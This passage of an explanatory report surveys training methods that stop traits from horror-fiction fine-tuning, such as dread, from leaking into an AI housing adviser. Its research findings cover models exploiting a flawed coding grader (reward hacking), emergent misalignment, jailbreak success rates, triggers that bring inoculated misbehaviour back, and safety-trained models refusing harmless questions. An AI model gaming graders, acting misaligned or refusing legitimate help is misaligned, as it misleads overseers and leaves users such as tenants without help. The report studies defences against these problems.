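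In Qwen3-4B trained on the goblin data with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the method reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A variant called replay, which adds ordinary answers written in advance by the original model to the training data, reduced mentions under other prompts to 4.0%. The method was less thorough with reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%.

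A developer could train the model on horror stories under a narrator prompt and use either the default prompt or the adviser prompt as the reference. The messages in the penalty term should include story-like ones from tenants, because a penalty based only on routine questions would do little to stop the model from responding with dread when a tenant mentions a noise at night. Nobody has tested either version on fiction.

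Riché and colleagues found that a similar penalty was the weakest of the methods they compared. They wanted one trained trait, such as answering in French, to spread to every conversation and another not to, but the penalty limited the spread of both. This weakness matters much less to a horror developer, who wants the horror to stay in the stories.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty nearly eliminated exploitation of the flawed coding grader and reduced accuracy only slightly. With the penalty, the model solved 44.2% of problems under the training prompt, compared with 45.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 38.0% before training. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) proposes a related penalty that preserves the difference a role prompt made before reinforcement learning. That penalty may apply more directly to an adviser prompt.

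### Asking for the unwanted trait in training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training examples and leaves it out when the model is used. Tan and colleagues illustrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the added request, the model learned both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost always answered new questions in English but still often used capitals, though less reliably than without the request.

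They suggest that the request makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In their tests, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. A prompt of similar form that didn't mention the flaw in the code did not help. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found that a prompt works better in training if it strongly brings out the trait before training starts.

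The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun to use it in training Claude. Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in Qwen3-4B. With no system prompt, the model exploited the flawed grader in 23.3% of answers after inoculation and 41.8% without it, and the results varied widely between runs. Most of the gain in accuracy also disappeared. The Anthropic researchers measured broad misalignment, while Zhao and colleagues measured the exploit itself. Model size may matter too.

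The closest these methods have come to fiction is a test of literary style. Riché and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers rewritten as poetic prose, using a prompt that asked for that style, then tested the model in other roles, including a customer-support agent. They found no clear new trigger for the style, although prompts for a creative-writing coach or a writing tutor, which already made the original model more poetic, did so slightly more after training. This is encouraging for an adviser's wording, but the test did not measure whether any advice had changed.

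Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, improved the method by taking the 5% of examples that were free of the unwanted trait, placing them under varied ordinary prompts, and repeating them until they made up a quarter of the training. The remaining examples kept the inoculation prompt. The unwanted trait then appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six of their setups. Varying the prompts seems to be important, because in the setup that used poetic style, putting the clean examples under a single helpful-assistant prompt worked worse than inoculating every example.

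Leaving a flawed example among the clean ones did much more damage than putting a clean example under the inoculation prompt. If developers training a model on horror fiction aren't sure whether a passage contains dread, they should therefore put it under the narrator prompt. They should also pair plain advice with many different prompts, including several that assign an adviser role.

Users can usually bring an inoculated trait back by asking for it. This is a serious fault when the trait is malice, and some researchers have tried to prevent it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains an inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is used again. The same training with a narrator prompt would also stop the model from writing fiction when given that prompt.

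A fiction service might adapt the method in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, which deletes the special token used as a label after training, so that no user can type it. In one test with Qwen, typing the English label made 32% of answers misaligned in a model trained with an earlier method, compared with 0.1% with this one. A service could instead keep the token and have its software insert it only when a user wants a story. But the method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and dread may be more like those than like reckless advice about sports. Words related to the token can also trigger the behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model had learned to associate bad behaviour with a "quarantine" token, and its misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.43 when the prompt mentioned a simulation.

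### Screening stories with persona vectors

A developer can also look for risky examples before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers compare the model's activity when a prompt calls for the trait and when a prompt suppresses it:

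v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Riché and colleagues built their vectors from five pairs of opposing prompts and 50 questions, with ten answers to each question under each prompt. Where they could, they kept only pairs in which a judge model found the trait in one answer but not the other. Such vectors predict how fine-tuning will shift a model's personality, and *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also used them to identify the training data responsible. It reports better accuracy from combining such vectors with a calculation of how each example would change the weights.

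Horror poses an obvious difficulty, because a vector for dread would flag nearly every story in the dataset. What the developer needs to find is dread that the request did not call for. One way would be to have the original model answer each request too, and subtract its score:

D(x, y) = a(x, y) · v − a(x, y<sub>0</sub>) · v

Here a is the model's average activity over an answer, y is the answer in the dataset and y<sub>0</sub> is the original model's own answer. If the user asked for a ghost story, both answers should score high and D should be small. If the user asked what was making a noise in the wall and the dataset's answer is a ghost, D should be large. The developer could delete such examples or add a request for horror to the prompt. This should find the data most likely to change an adviser, but the developer needs access to the model's internal activity, and no one has tried the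 method on a fiction dataset.

### Training a safe role into the weights

A developer could train the desired character into the model instead of limiting what fiction training changes. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this with a role described as honest, kind and competent. They collected about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of values, and had the large model Qwen3-Max answer them in that role. Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday situations and answered those, so that the trained model would not just learn to fill in questionnaires. They added a small number of refusals and fine-tuned smaller models on the result, without naming the role.

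The researchers compared this training with putting the same role description in the system prompt, using a model with 4 billion weights. Harmful requests and jailbreaks succeeded 37.2% of the time on the original model, 33.0% with the prompt and 18.8% after the training. The differences were proportionally larger when the researchers forced each answer to begin by agreeing to the request, with rates of 24.7%, 16.7% and 5.0%.

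Models that were already assistants gained less. Under the forced openings, the attack success rate against one small Qwen assistant rose from 22.5% to 28.6%. Helpfulness also fell. Another Qwen assistant fully answered only 66.4% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, though this was better than the 56.8% after ordinary safety training. Tenants ask about gas, flames and fumes, so an adviser with this habit could refuse tenants who need help.

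Pang and colleagues did not test professional advice. A developer could write a role in which the model looks for ordinary causes first and trusts engineers, then fine-tune the model on that role after training it on horror fiction. It is unknown whether the model would still write good horror afterwards.

### Keeping fiction in a separate model

The simplest alternative is to use a model without the horror training as the adviser, which leaves nothing to carry over. With full fine-tuning, that means running two complete models. With LoRA, the company needs only one, because removing the small add-on restores the original weights. It can attach the add-on when someone wants a story and detach it when a tenant needs advice.

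This only works if the developer has kept the add-on separate instead of merging it into the weights. Software also has to send each request to the right version. A tenant should start a new conversation after a ghost story, because otherwise the original model would continue from text full of horror. The developer should also keep the horror model's conversations out of the adviser's later training data, to avoid a loop like the one that produced ChatGPT's goblins.

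Riché and colleagues use removable add-ons the other way round. They train one add-on on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and keep it attached while a second add-on learns from the mixed data. Afterwards they remove the first. In their main tests, the basic version left no new surprising triggers, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait. This method might suit a company that wants an adviser model to learn vivid, clear explanation from fiction without also picking up the fiction's dread.

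The table compares the remedies, including SaRFT, Zhao, Hu and colleagues' penalty on risky role-play examples.

| Remedy | Main cost | Closest test to fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-preserving regularization | Running a frozen copy during training, or writing replay answers first | Goblins in chat answers |
| Inoculation prompting | Unexpected triggers, and sometimes weaker learning of wanted traits | Ordinary answers in poetic prose |
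| Screening with persona vectors | Access to internal activity, and the loss or repair of some examples | None |
| Safe-role training | Refusals of harmless questions, and possibly weaker fiction | None |
| SaRFT | Some loss of safety remains, especially against jailbreaks | Character role-play, including Freddy Krueger |
| Separate model or add-on | Extra storage and reliable routing | None needed for the adviser, whose weights stay the same |

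Only SaRFT has been tested on fictional characters, and that test measured refusals and role-play quality, not professional advice. A separate add-on is the safest choice for a housing company that can keep role-play and professional advice apart. Some products can't separate them, such as an interactive story that teaches tenants what to do about a gas leak. The developer of such a product could combine a narrator prompt with persona-preserving regularization, and would need to rerun the whole test, including the story-like questions.
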